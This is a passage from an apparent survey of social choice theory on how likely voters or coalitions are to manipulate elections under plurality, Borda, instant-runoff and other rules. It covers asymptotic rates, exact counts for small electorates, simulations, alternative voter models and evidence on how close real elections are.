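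One of Xia's examples uses two distributions over the six rankings of three alternatives. The first gives three rankings probability 1/4 each and the remaining three 1/12 each, and the second does the reverse. No voter's distribution is uniform, but if half the voters have each distribution, the average is uniform, and the Borda rule is manipulable by one voter with probability Θ(1/√n).

In general, there are four possible cases for a change of winner from a to b. Plurality with three candidates can illustrate them.

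- No profile with n voters allows the change, so its probability is zero.
- Whatever the adversary does, a's expected vote is well behind someone else's. Then a almost never wins to begin with, and the probability is exponentially small for groups of any size.
- The adversary can make a and b level in expectation, with c no higher. The probability then grows with B until B is about √n.
- The expected result always has a ahead by a fixed share of the electorate, but a large enough group could close the gap. The probability is exponentially small until B reaches a certain fraction of n and then rises sharply.

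For the last case, suppose a has 40% support and b 35%, and that 20% of voters rank c first, b second and a last. In a large electorate, a group of 4% of the voters almost certainly cannot elect b, while 6% almost certainly can. The theorem does not cover groups very close to the threshold, which is 5% here.

The adversary can also tamper with ballots after seeing them. If it may change any fixed fraction of them, however small, the probability that at least one voter can manipulate no longer tends to zero under the listed rules. For large n, a fixed fraction of n far exceeds √n, so the adversary can create a near-tie. With a million voters, 1% of the ballots is 10,000, while a typical winning margin under impartial culture is several hundred votes. This version allows strong correlation between ballots, but because it is a worst case, it does not predict the effect of real correlation.

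### Groups of about √n voters

The winning margin under impartial culture is typically of order √n, and each willing voter can reduce it by a fixed number of points. A group therefore needs about √n members, or about 100 in an election with 10,000 voters, for a fair chance of changing the winner. For three candidates, the probabilities can be calculated from the normal approximation to the margin.

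| Largest group allowed | Some group can manipulate: plurality | Some group can manipulate: Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 14% | 8% |
| 50 | 60% | 38% |
| 100 | 89% | 66% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 93% |

At first, each extra member raises a group's chance of manipulating the election by about as much as a single voter's chance alone. Later members add less, because smaller groups could already manipulate most of the close elections. In a plurality election with a million voters, the median size of the smallest successful group is about 400, or 0.04% of the electorate.

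These are the chances that a suitable group exists somewhere in the electorate. A group of 100 voters chosen in advance would include only about 17 with the ranking needed for a given leader and runner-up, so its chance under plurality is about 23% instead of 89%.

The threshold at √n was known before the exact rate. Pazner and Wesley, and also Peleg, had shown that groups smaller than this almost always fail to manipulate the election. Walsh reports that Procaccia and Rosenschein proved in 2007 that for most scoring rules and many distributions of votes, the chance of changing the result tends to 0 if the group grows more slowly than √n and to 1 if it grows faster. Xia and Conitzer extended the result to generalized scoring rules in 2008. For groups of about n^p voters with p between 1/2 and 1, Walsh gives Xia and Conitzer's bound on the chance of failure under uniform votes as exp(−Θ(n^(2p−1))).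 Xia's 2023 survey gives exp(−Θ(n)), which is too small because the winning margin under impartial culture exceeds n^p with a higher probability than that.

Walsh simulated elections at the threshold itself. Three candidates competed under veto, n voters with random weights had already cast random vetoes, and a group of additional voters wanted to elect a particular candidate. Walsh ran 10,000 elections for each combination of sizes and plotted the group's chance of success against x, the group's size divided by √n. The results for different n fell on nearly the same smooth curve, close to 1 − (2/3)e⁻ˣ. The chance is one third at x = 0, because the chosen candidate may already be winning, and about 75% at x = 1. The size of the weights made no visible difference.

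So √n is a threshold, since much smaller groups fail and much larger ones succeed, but the change is gradual. Xia's 2012 paper generalizes this to any generalized scoring rule with whole-number weights and any distribution from which voters draw independently. With probability as close to 1 as one likes, the number of ballots someone must change to reach a given goal is zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite if the goal is impossible. The result does not extend to all rules that treat voters alike, because the rule that requires a lead of n^γ can need a number of changes between √n and n.

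### Comparing rules by the size of group they require

Kim and Roush showed in 1996 that, with no limit on the group's size, the probability that some group can manipulate the election tends to 1 for every scoring rule except veto. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, prove that it does so exponentially fast. With m candidates, about one voter in m(m − 1) ranks the winner last and the runner-up just above. These voters can all move the runner-up to first place, and since the winner's margin is only of order √n, there are almost always more than enough of them to change the result.

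Under veto, voters who rank the winner last already veto that candidate and can do nothing more. With three candidates, the useful voters are those who rank the runner-up b first, the winner a second and c last. Each of them can veto a instead of c, which lowers a's score by one point and raises c's by one. To elect b, they must bring a below b before c rises above b, which is possible only if b's score is closer to a's than to c's. By symmetry, the probability of this tends to one half.

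Pritchard and Slinko therefore compare rules by how large a group is needed to manipulate them. They divide the winning margin by the most one willing voter can take off it, and call the result the threshold coalition size. Under impartial culture, its average is approximately C√n, where C is proportional to the standard deviation of the points on a ballot divided by the most one voter can take off the margin. A rule is harder to manipulate by this measure if it spreads the candidates' totals widely but lets each manipulator reduce the margin only slightly.

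| Candidates | Plurality | Borda | Approval of the top ⌊m/2⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.846 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.366 | 0.472 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.352 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.284 |

Under the rule in the last column, each voter gives one point to each of their top ⌊m/2⌋ candidates. Pritchard and Slinko prove that, among all scoring rules, Borda has the highest C for three or four candidates and this approval rule has the highest for five or more. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, the average threshold is about 85 voters under Borda and 49 under plurality, a ratio of √3. The two rules' chances of manipulation by a single voter have the same ratio, because in large electorates the margin's distribution has the same shape under every scoring rule with the same number of candidates.

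These averages are higher than those in an earlier simulation by John Chamberlin. For 1,000 voters and three candidates, Chamberlin found an average smallest group of 12.4 under plurality and 15.4 under Borda, compared with 15.4 and 26.8 from the formula. Pritchard and Slinko suggest that this is because Chamberlin averaged only over profiles that groups could manipulate under all four rules he studied. Groups could manipulate one of those rules, Hare's, only about 30% of the time, so the profiles included in the average may be easier to manipulate than most.

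The threshold is not always the size of the smallest group that can manipulate. A group large enough to lift b over a may let c overtake both. This makes no difference to the average in large electorates for plurality, Borda and the approval rules, but it matters for rules close to veto. Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place 1 − p and last place 0, with p small. Voters who rank b, a, c can reduce a's score substantially by ranking a last, but this raises c. The group may also need voters who rank c, b, a to keep c from winning, and each of them can transfer only p points from c to b. As p shrinks, the average size of the smallest group becomes arbitrarily large relative to √n. Pritchard and Slinko think it absurd to conclude that a rule keeps improving as it approaches veto, so they prefer to compare rules by the threshold.

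Pritchard and Wilson derive the whole limiting distribution of the smallest manipulating group's size, not just its average, including the chance that no group can manipulate. Finding the smallest group for a given profile would normally require deciding how many voters of each of the m! types to recruit and what each should report. They show that in large electorates only manipulation in favour of the runner-up matters, and that the group need only recruit voters who rank the runner-up immediately above the winner. These voters' honest ballots do the least to help the runner-up against the winner, so they can help the most by changing their ballots. The problem then reduces to a linear program with two variables, however many candidates there are. Comparing rules this way, Pritchard and Wilson find that resistance to manipulation with five, six or more candidates is quite different from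 the three- and four-candidate cases that most earlier work analysed.

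## Exact counts and simulations for small electorates

The constants given so far apply to large electorates, but many committees have only five or ten members. For groups that small, one can count the manipulable profiles exactly and measure the error in the limit formula.

### Plurality with three to a hundred voters

With three voters, three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking, 36 of the 216 profiles are manipulable under plurality, or one in six. With four voters, there are 1,296 profiles. A voter can manipulate only if one candidate has two first places and the others have one each, and whether manipulation is possible then depends on which candidate has two.

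- If it is a, nobody can manipulate. A supporter of b could bring c level with a, or the reverse, but a wins the tie.
- If it is b, the voter who ranks c first can vote for a, who then ties with b and wins. This voter gains if they prefer a to b, which is true in half of these profiles. The voter who ranks a first can't do the same for c, because b wins a tie with c.
- If it is c, the voter who ranks a first can elect b, and the voter who ranks b first can elect a. At least one of them has the necessary second choice in three quarters of these profiles.

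Each case covers 192 profiles, so 96 + 144 = 240 profiles are manipulable. That is 5/27 (18.5%) of all profiles, a larger share than with three voters. The share keeps rising until there are 14 voters.

| Voters | Manipulable profiles, exact | 1.466/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 46.4% |
| 14 | 29.1% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 32.8% |
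| 50 | 19.2% | 20.7% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 14.7% |

The share rises at first because a close result can be manipulated only if some voter ranks the third candidate first and the runner-up second. When five voters split 2–2–1, the third candidate's only supporter ranks the runner-up second with probability 1/2. When 14 voters split 5–5–4, at least one of the third candidate's four supporters does so with probability 15/16. In very small electorates, this effect outweighs the fact that close results become rarer as the number of voters grows.

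The formula is about 8% too high for 50 voters and 5% too high for 100, so it is a fair guide from about 50 voters on. Below 14 voters, the formula falls as the electorate grows, while the actual chance of manipulation rises. Each exact count is correct for its own n but doesn't show how fast the chance shrinks in large electorates. Someone who had only the counts for 3 to 14 voters would wrongly conclude that manipulation becomes easier as the electorate grows.

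Exact counts are possible well beyond 30 voters if a rule treats all voters alike, because one then only needs the number of voters with each ranking. Ivanov (2023), in *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures for the Case of Large Numbers of Voters*, remarks that even a supercomputer could not generate every profile for more than 30 voters. With three candidates, 30 voters can form about 2 × 10²³ profiles, but there are only 324,632 possible sets of ranking counts. For 100 voters there are about 97 million sets. One can weight each set by the number of profiles that produce it. For plurality, the first-place totals and the chance of a suitable second choice are enough.

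### Early counts for Borda and other rules

Nitzan's 1985 study compared plurality, Borda and an unrestricted scheme in which voters distribute points however they choose, under impartial culture. For a fixed number of voters, both instability and manipulability increased with the number of candidates. The unrestricted scheme was always the most unstable of the three and plurality the least. Manipulability followed the same order only when the number of voters was small enough.

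With three candidates, whether Borda or plurality is more manipulable depends on the number of voters. In large electorates, Borda is less manipulable (0.85/√n against 1.47/√n), although it is more unstable (3.4/√n against 2.93/√n). But with three voters, Borda is manipulable in 51 of 216 profiles and plurality in only 36.

In Kelly's counts for two voters, Borda was manipulable in 14 of 36 profiles (39%) with three candidates and 348 of 576 (60%) with four, an increase in line with Nitzan's finding. With three candidates, the count rose from 14 to 18 when the first voter's ranking broke ties instead of alphabetical order.

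Borda had looked very good beside rules picked at random, but that is a low standard. Kelly also sampled 1,000 rules under which moving a candidate up on a ballot never makes that candidate lose. With two voters and three candidates, these rules were manipulable in 13.4 of the 36 profiles on average, slightly fewer than Borda's 14. (Kelly could not prove that the sampling method gave every such rule an equal chance.)

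In 1999 Fuad Aleskerov and Eldeniz Kurbanov checked every profile for some larger cases, which according to Ivanov had three to five candidates and three to ten voters. Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues reprint some of the three-candidate results in *Computing the Degree of Manipulability in the Case of Multiple Choice*. Plurality is manipulable in 16.67% of profiles with three voters and 18.52% with four, which agrees with the counts above. With the same change in voters, Borda rises from 23.6% to 31.0%, and Black's procedure, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, rises from 11.1% to 14.4%. The initial rise therefore occurs under other rules as well as plurality, and Aleskerov and Karabekyan (2015) find a similar early peak for Hare and Nanson in *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures in Impartial Anonymous Culture*.

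Smith (1999), in *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions*, used random sampling to estimate four measures of manipulability for small electorates. Borda was especially manipulable when the manipulator knew everyone else's preferences. Two majority-based methods, minimax (also called maximin) and one that chooses from the uncovered set, did relatively well whether the manipulator knew all of these preferences or none. The uncovered set consists roughly of the candidates who beat each other candidate by majority, either directly or by beating someone who does.

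### When ties stand

Alphabetical tie-breaking gives candidate a an advantage. Aleskerov and colleagues instead let tied candidates win together and assume that each voter can rank all the possible sets of winners. For very small electorates, the chance of manipulation then depends heavily on how voters rank the tied outcomes.

Suppose three voters have three different favourites under plurality, so that all three candidates tie. A cautious voter, who judges a set of winners first by its worst member, prefers their second choice to the tie and can elect that candidate by voting for them. If voters are cautious, all 48 such profiles are therefore manipulable, or 22.2% of the total. An optimistic voter, who looks first at the best member, prefers the tie because it includes their favourite, so no profile is manipulable if voters are optimistic.

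Ties also make the results fluctuate as n changes. Aleskerov and colleagues point out that a three-way plurality tie is possible only when the number of voters is divisible by three, so plurality's manipulable share has a cycle of three. For rules that depend only on pairwise majorities, the share alternates between odd and even electorates, because only an even number of voters can split equally. Ivanov finds cycles of six for Hare and Coombs and no visible cycle for Borda. Earlier studies found that the share could differ by a factor of three to five between odd and even electorates, so a comparison at a single small n can be misleading.

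### Simulations with up to 10,000 voters

Ivanov simulated nine rules under impartial culture, with three candidates and 3 to 10,000 voters, without breaking ties. For each electorate size, the program drew a million random profiles and tried all five false ballots for every voter. The runs took three weeks on a personal computer.

For Hare's rule, Ivanov gives results for three electorate sizes, enough for a simple test of the 1/√n rate. If the rate is right, the manipulable share multiplied by √n should approach a constant. Risk-loving voters here compare sets of winners by the chance of getting the best candidate, and risk-averse voters by the chance of getting the worst.

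| Voters | Risk-loving: share | Share × √n | Risk-averse: share | Share × √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7.88% | 0.75 | 9.54% | 0.91 |
| 990 | 2.53% | 0.80 | 2.65% | 0.83 |
| 9,990 | 0.804% | 0.80 | 0.814% | 0.81 |

It does settle down, at about 0.80. The near-tie calculation for the runoff gives the same number if candidates who tie for last place drop out together. (With alphabetical tie-breaking it gave 0.75.)

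The two kinds of voter differ only in how they rank a sole win for their middle candidate, a tie between their best and worst candidates, and a tie among all three. One ballot can usually switch between these outcomes only if two close results occur together, which has probability of order 1/n. The difference between the columns therefore shrinks faster than the shares. At 9,990 voters it is about as large as the sampling error in one of the estimates, so there is only weak evidence for Ivanov's remark that a difference still exists there.

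Ivanov also divides each rule's manipulable share by that of Nanson's procedure and finds that these ratios converge as n grows, as one would expect if the rules have the same rate but different constants. For cautious voters, the average ratio is 3.81 for plurality, 2.22 for Borda, 1.39 for Hare and 1.09 for the inverse Borda rule. Nanson's procedure is the least manipulable of the nine rules for every electorate of more than 26 voters, but Hare is sometimes less manipulable in smaller ones. For optimistic voters, Hare is less manipulable than Nanson in 34 of the 66 electorates with 3 to 68 voters, and Nanson is always less manipulable in larger ones.

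### Where the constants come from

A rule's constant depends on how likely each value of a score gap is, how many of those values some voter can exploit, and how often a close result affects the winner. Plurality and Borda differ only in the first, which explains why the ratio between their constants is √3, or about 1.73. Ivanov's figures give a ratio of 3.81/2.22, or about 1.72.

The treatment of ties changes the second factor. If ties stand, a supporter of the third candidate can gain under plurality by turning a one-vote defeat for their preferred front-runner into a tie, or a tie into a win. Each pair of front-runners therefore has three exploitable results (either front-runner ahead by one vote, or a tie) instead of two. The constant rises from 1.47 to 2.20, which is about what Ivanov's figures imply. Plurality is thus a third less manipulable with alphabetical tie-breaking than when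 ties stand, however large the electorate.

The third factor gives Hare a lower constant, because a close contest to avoid elimination often has no effect on who wins the final.

### One manipulator under the single transferable vote

Toby Walsh argued that experiments can show whether hidden constants matter in elections of realistic size. In *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), he ran 1,000 random elections for each combination of voter and candidate numbers, using powers of two up to 128. The chance of successful manipulation fell smoothly as voters were added, and was substantial only with few voters and few candidates.

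In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) counts a success when one manipulator can make a randomly chosen candidate win, with ties broken in the manipulator's favor. This differs from manipulation as defined so far, because the chosen candidate may already be winning and the manipulator need not prefer that candidate. With m candidates, the chance of success therefore stays above 1/m however many people vote. For four candidates, it cannot fall below 25%, and an estimate from 1,000 elections has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 128 voters, the manipulator probably adds only a few points to the 25%, so the experiment is too coarse to test the 1/√n rate.

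Finding a successful ballot under this rule is hard in the worst case when the number of candidates, m, can grow. The best earlier method was guaranteed to finish only within a number of steps proportional to 1.62ᵐ, which exceeds 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. In practice, with 128 voters and 128 candidates, Walsh's improved program took about three minutes on average to find a successful ballot or prove that none existed. Smaller elections usually took seconds. At these sizes, then, computation is little obstacle to a voter who knows the other ballots.

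### Why rankings of rules disagree

Smith found Borda especially manipulable, but its constant for large electorates is well below plurality's. The results differ partly because of the size of the electorate, but the choice of measure can reverse the order of the two rules even when n is large.

Plurality has more manipulable profiles than Borda. But when one vote can change the result, about a third of voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda, compared with a sixth under plurality. A voter chosen in advance can therefore manipulate with probability about 0.282/√n under Borda and 0.244/√n under plurality.

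Saari's *Susceptibility to manipulation* uses a different measure, in which a small group tries to move one candidate above another. It accounts for both the impact of the group's false ballots and how often the totals are close enough for that impact to matter. For three candidates, Borda is the least susceptible scoring rule, and plurality and veto are the most susceptible. Borda gives a strategic ballot the largest expected impact, but its symmetrical points leave comparatively few profiles near a tie. For four candidates, the least susceptible scoring rule gives equal points to the top two, and for five it gives 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0.

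This ordering also depends on the model of voters. Saari uses impartial anonymous culture, which treats every possible division of a large electorate among the rankings as equally likely. Under impartial culture, the same measure is about 15% higher for Borda than for plurality, which is also the ratio for a named voter.

Saari attributes the conflict with Nitzan's results to the manipulators' share of the electorate. In a group of three, one voter is a third of the electorate, so close results are common and each ballot has more effect. This fits the exact counts, in which Borda is more manipulable than plurality with three or four voters.

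Results also depend on who is assumed to vote strategically. Saari proves that for any scoring rule, some mix of strategic voters makes that rule the least susceptible to manipulation. For example, only supporters of the third candidate could gain by manipulating a three-candidate plurality election, so if they always vote honestly, nobody manipulates it. Saari therefore recommends being suspicious of any claim about a rule's manipulability that rests on a few examples or restrictive assumptions about voters.

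## Other models of voters and the record of real elections

The voting rule usually affects only the constant in front of 1/√n, but a different model of how people vote can change the rate. This can happen even in an election between two candidates.

### Even, uneven and uncertain support

Suppose each of n other voters, with n even, independently votes for candidate a with probability p. As in the coin-toss calculation, the votes can split evenly in C(n, n/2) ways, but each way now has probability p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2) instead of 1/2ⁿ. So

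P(tie) = [C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ] × (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

The part in square brackets is the coin-toss probability, about 0.798/√n. The other factor equals 1 if p is exactly one half. For any other fixed p, it shrinks exponentially because it is a number below 1 raised to a power that grows with n. Even if p is 0.51, 4p(1 − p) is 0.9996. With 10,000 voters, the factor is the 5,000th power of that number, or 0.135, and with a million voters it is the 500,000th power, or about 10⁻⁸⁷.

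A forecaster who expected an even split in the million-voter election and was wrong by one percentage point would therefore overestimate the chance of a tie by a factor of 10⁸⁷. Nobody knows p exactly before an election, so it makes more sense to treat it as uncertain. In the simplest version, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which for two candidates is the same as impartial anonymous culture (IAC).

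The chance of a tie is then exactly 1/(n + 1). We can model each voter as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing a if the number is below p, which happens with probability p. Since p is also a random number between 0 and 1, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 numbers. Candidate a's total is the number of voters' numbers below p, so it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 values from 0 to n, only one of which is a tie.

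| Other voters | Support exactly 50% | Support exactly 51% | Support equally likely to be anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080% | about 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.00010% |

The last column falls only like 1/n, even though almost every fixed value of p gives exponential decay, because nearly all ties come from values of p within about 1/√n of one half. The chance that p lands in that range is of order 1/√n, and the chance of a tie if it does is also of order 1/√n, so the overall chance is of order 1/n.

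Gelman and colleagues credit the 1/n rule to I. J. Good and L. S. Mayer (1975) and to Chamberlain and Rothschild's *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). Chamberlain and Rothschild saw an advantage in a model whose predictions do not change sharply when expected support moves slightly away from an even split.

### Voters in blocs

A model in which all voters share one p is as extreme as one in which each voter flips a separate coin. In 1977, Philip Straffin suggested a model between the two while studying votes on amendments to the Canadian constitution. He thought British Columbia and Québec might act independently, while the four Atlantic provinces might judge an amendment by common values.

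Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, worked out how such groupings affect the chance of a decisive vote. They divide N voters into groups and give each group its own p, drawn independently and uniformly at random. If the groups stay small as the electorate grows, the chance still falls as 1/√N, though the constant can change. For an electorate made up of couples, for instance, it is 0.691 instead of 0.798. If the number of groups is fixed and the groups grow, the chance falls as 1/N.

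The number of large groups then affects only the constant multiplying 1/N. With two equal groups, the chance of a decisive vote is about 2/N, because two independent values of p are more likely to average out near one half than a single value. With a fairly large number K of equal groups, the chance is about 1.38√K/N. If a million voters form 100 equal groups, a vote is decisive about 14 times in a million, compared with about 800 times in a million if each voter tosses a coin.

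### Three candidates under impartial anonymous culture

With three candidates, there are six possible rankings, and impartial anonymous culture (IAC) makes every set of counts of voters holding each ranking equally likely. A near-unanimous set of counts is therefore as likely as an evenly divided one, and close results are rarer than under impartial culture. Slinko proved that under IAC, for any scoring rule and for elimination rules based on scores, the chance that some k voters could together change the winner is at most Dk/n, where D does not depend on k or n. For a single voter, this bound is O(1/n), compared with O(1/√n) under impartial culture.

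To see the difference, we can again treat profiles as points in space, where the profiles that B voters can manipulate form a thin layer. Under impartial culture, this layer cuts through a cloud of points about √n wide. Under IAC, the ranking counts vary by a fixed fraction of n, so the cloud is about n wide and the layer contains only about B/n of the probability.

Like the counting proof for impartial culture, Slinko's proof bounds the chance that two candidates' scores are close. Each possible score gap corresponds to a linear equation in the m! ranking counts, so the main task is to show that each such equation holds with probability at most a constant times 1/n.

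Slinko does this by induction on the number of rankings, ℓ. With two rankings there are n + 1 ways to divide the voters, and the equation allows at most one of them. With more, at least one ranking has no more than n/ℓ voters. Set those voters aside. The remaining voters are equally likely to be divided among the other rankings in any way, and their counts must satisfy an equation with one unknown fewer. There are still at least n − n/ℓ of them, so the previous step bounds the probability by a constant times 1/n. Adding the bounds for all ℓ choices of the small group completes the step. (Sometimes removing a ranking leaves an equation that is always true or always false. Slinko treats these cases separately. The original equation then fixes one ranking's count outright, which has probability at most ℓ/n.)

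The constants multiply at each step, reaching 1,080 for six rankings. For the Borda rule with three candidates, summing over nine possible gaps for each of three pairs gives a bound of about 29,000/n. The theorem therefore establishes the rate but is useless for estimating the probability in a town election.

Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, studied exactly when a single voter or a coalition can manipulate a three-candidate election. According to Slinko, they found that the chance that some single voter can manipulate under IAC is asymptotically 25/(12n) for Borda and 5/(4n) for Copeland, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n for both rules.

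The near-tie method gives the same constants. Under the Borda rule, a given score gap near zero has a probability of about 25/(36n). There are six ordered pairs of leader and runner-up, and the third candidate trails in half of the close results, so the total is 6 × ½ × 25/(36n) = 25/(12n). The same calculation gives 55/(18n) for plurality.

| Rule (three candidates) | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture | With about 10,000 voters |
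|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.47/√n | 3.06/n | 1.5% and 0.031% |
| Borda | 0.85/√n | 2.08/n | 0.85% and 0.021% |
| Copeland (odd n) | 0.53/√n | 1.25/n | 0.53% and 0.013% |

The three rules rank in the same order of manipulability under both models, but that order holds only for single voters. If coalitions can be of any size, the manipulable share under IAC tends to roughly one half for Borda, 7/24 (about 29%) for plurality and 3/16 (about 19%) for Copeland. Borda is thus less manipulable than plurality by one voter but more manipulable by large groups. A single voter needs an almost exact tie, while a large group can overturn a substantial margin, whose size depends on how many people want the change and how much their ballots can move the scores.

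These limits are below the 100% that both Borda and plurality reach under impartial culture. Under IAC, a manipulating group typically has to be a fixed fraction of the electorate, and in many profiles no group of willing voters is large enough.

### One ranking with extra weight

Unlike those two models, the perturbed culture, which Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967, can give some candidates an advantage in advance. Each voter independently holds the same ranking, 1, 2, …, m, with probability θ, and otherwise holds a uniformly random ranking. Setting θ to zero gives impartial culture.

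For a single manipulator, the effect under most rules is the same as that of uneven support between two candidates. With three candidates and θ = 0.02, candidate 1 is expected to get 34.7% of first places and the others 32.7% each. In a plurality election with a million voters, the expected lead is 20,000 votes with a standard deviation of only about 820, so the chance that one voter can manipulate is negligible. Veto is an exception because the favoured ranking puts candidate 3 last and so vetoes only that candidate. Candidates 1 and 2 remain level in expectation, and one voter's chance of manipulating still falls only like 1/√n.

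In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) used this model to study manipulation by coalitions of any size, whereas the 1/√n bound concerns a single voter. He found a threshold for each rule he examined. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can manipulate tends to 1 if θ is below the threshold and to 0 if θ is above it. Convergence is exponentially fast in both cases.

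Under plurality, candidate 1 gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of first places. A share (1 − θ)/2 of voters prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1. If they all vote for candidate 2, they succeed when their share is larger than candidate 1's, so the threshold is θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2), or one seventh for three candidates. With three candidates and θ = 0.10, candidate 1 has 40% of first places and 45% of voters prefer candidate 2, so the coalition wins. With θ = 0.20, candidate 1 has 46.7% and the potential coalition has only 40%, so it fails.

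The threshold is zero for instant-runoff voting, also called Hare's rule. Durand explains this using a Super Condorcet Winner, his term for a candidate whose share of first places is above average in every set of surviving candidates that includes them. Suppose a coalition wants to replace such a candidate, x, with y. As long as y survives, every voter who ranks x first among the survivors prefers x to y, and so has no reason to join. The coalition therefore can't take first places away from x, so x stays above average and is never eliminated for having the fewest. Under the perturbed culture, any θ above zero makes candidate 1 a Super Condorcet Winner in almost every large electorate.

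*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extended the analysis to the other standard rules that use rankings. A lower threshold means a smaller advantage for the leading candidate is enough to protect the election.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runoff between the top two | 0% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
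| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Nanson | 14.3% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Black | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Coombs | 25.0% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| Bucklin | 25.0% | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| Borda | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Veto | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Durand compared these thresholds with two collections of real preferences, each with 3 to 11 candidates. One contains 11,215 profiles made by slightly perturbing 2,243 sets of Netflix ratings. The other contains 10,044 profiles made from only 162 sets of ballots collected by the organisation FairVote, mostly from political elections. Many FairVote voters had ranked only some candidates, so Durand completed their rankings at random.

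With five candidates, ranking the rules by threshold gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how often coalitions could manipulate them in the data. The main exceptions are Bucklin and Coombs. Rates of manipulability are much lower in the FairVote data than in the Netflix data, so the model is better at ranking rules than at predicting the rates themselves. Durand's earlier paper found that no coalition could manipulate instant-runoff voting in 95.9% of the Netflix profiles and 96.3% of the FairVote profiles. Almost all of these profiles had a Super Condorcet Winner.

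A coalition can have just one member, so if no coalition can manipulate a profile, no single voter can either. A single voter could therefore manipulate instant-runoff voting in at most about 4% of the profiles in these data, and presumably in far fewer, since even the smallest electorate had 1,000 voters.

### Is impartial culture too unrealistic?

Xia notes that impartial culture is widely criticized as unrealistic, and that conclusions drawn from it may therefore have limited practical implications. In Durand's data, real voters agree with one another far more than they would if their rankings were random. With three candidates and many voters, impartial culture predicts that 8.8% of profiles have no Condorcet winner, and the share rises with more candidates. The share was 0.7% in the Netflix profiles and 0.02% in the FairVote profiles.

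Impartial culture is commonly defended as a benchmark because it requires no data about a particular country or year and treats all voters and all candidates alike. IAC shares these properties but gives a different rate, because symmetry among voters and candidates does not determine whether voters are independent. Gelman and colleagues report that some researchers have called random voting perhaps the only possible choice before seeing any data, which is too strong given this alternative.

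Impartial culture is also a poor benchmark for comparing rules when coalitions can be large, because the probability of manipulation tends to 1 for many rules. This is partly why Durand raised θ above zero.

A better defence, at least of the upper bound, is that impartial culture usually exaggerates how often elections are close. A bound on manipulation derived from a model with too many near-ties is too high, but still valid. Some individual voters are an exception. Suppose voters are independent, two front-runners are exactly level and a third candidate is weak. A supporter of the third candidate can then be nearly twice as likely to have an opportunity to manipulate a plurality election as under impartial culture, though the chance that at least one voter has an opportunity is lower. The supporter's chance is still of order 1/√n, and the O(1/√n) bound also holds in Xia's wider model, in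 which an adversary chooses each voter's distribution.

The exaggeration matters if one uses the rate to compare electorates of different sizes. Penrose's square-root rule for allocating votes in an assembly depends on the claim that a citizen of a country 100 times larger than another has a tenth as much influence on the national result. If the true figure is nearer a hundredth, the rule gives large countries too few votes. Most of the evidence on how often elections are close comes from this dispute about voting power.

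### How close real elections are

Penrose had tested the independence assumption by 1952. If N voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, the difference D between the two sides' totals has variance N, so D²/N should average about 1 over many elections. Le Breton and colleagues report that Penrose calculated this quantity for 26 American presidential elections and found an average far above 1. He concluded that people voted in blocs, and used the average to estimate the size of a bloc. A margin of two percentage points among 100 million voters would give a D²/N of 40,000.

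Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, measured how often single votes decide elections. In US congressional elections, one vote in every 89,000 went to a candidate who tied or won by exactly one vote. In elections to state legislatures, it was one in 15,000. If voters tossed coins, the expected share of such votes would be about 0.798/√n. A share as low as one in 89,000 would then require about five billion voters in a congressional district, and one in 15,000 would require more than 140 million in a state legislative district.

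These frequencies are somewhat uncertain because one-vote margins are so rare that a few elections can change the estimate. Mulligan and Hunter also point out that narrow margins trigger recounts and other procedures, which affect how often the final margin is a single vote. Manipulation also requires more than a one-vote margin, which is only a precondition.

Gelman and colleagues avoided the problem of rare events by looking at all margins instead of only the smallest. They fitted a curve of the form cn^α to the percentage margins in each American state in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The exponent α would be −0.5 if voters were independent and evenly split, because the typical percentage margin would then shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and it would be 0 if the margin did not depend on the size of the electorate. The best fit was −0.16.

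They repeated the analysis for both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House and Senate, and national elections in Europe, leaving out contests in which the loser got less than 10% of the vote. In every case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Overall, percentage margins shrink at most slightly as electorates grow, perhaps in proportion to n^(−0.1), so the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly like n^(−0.9). Multiplying the electorate by 100 then makes a decisive vote about 63 times rarer, compared with 10 times under the 1/√n rule and 100 times under the 1/n rule.

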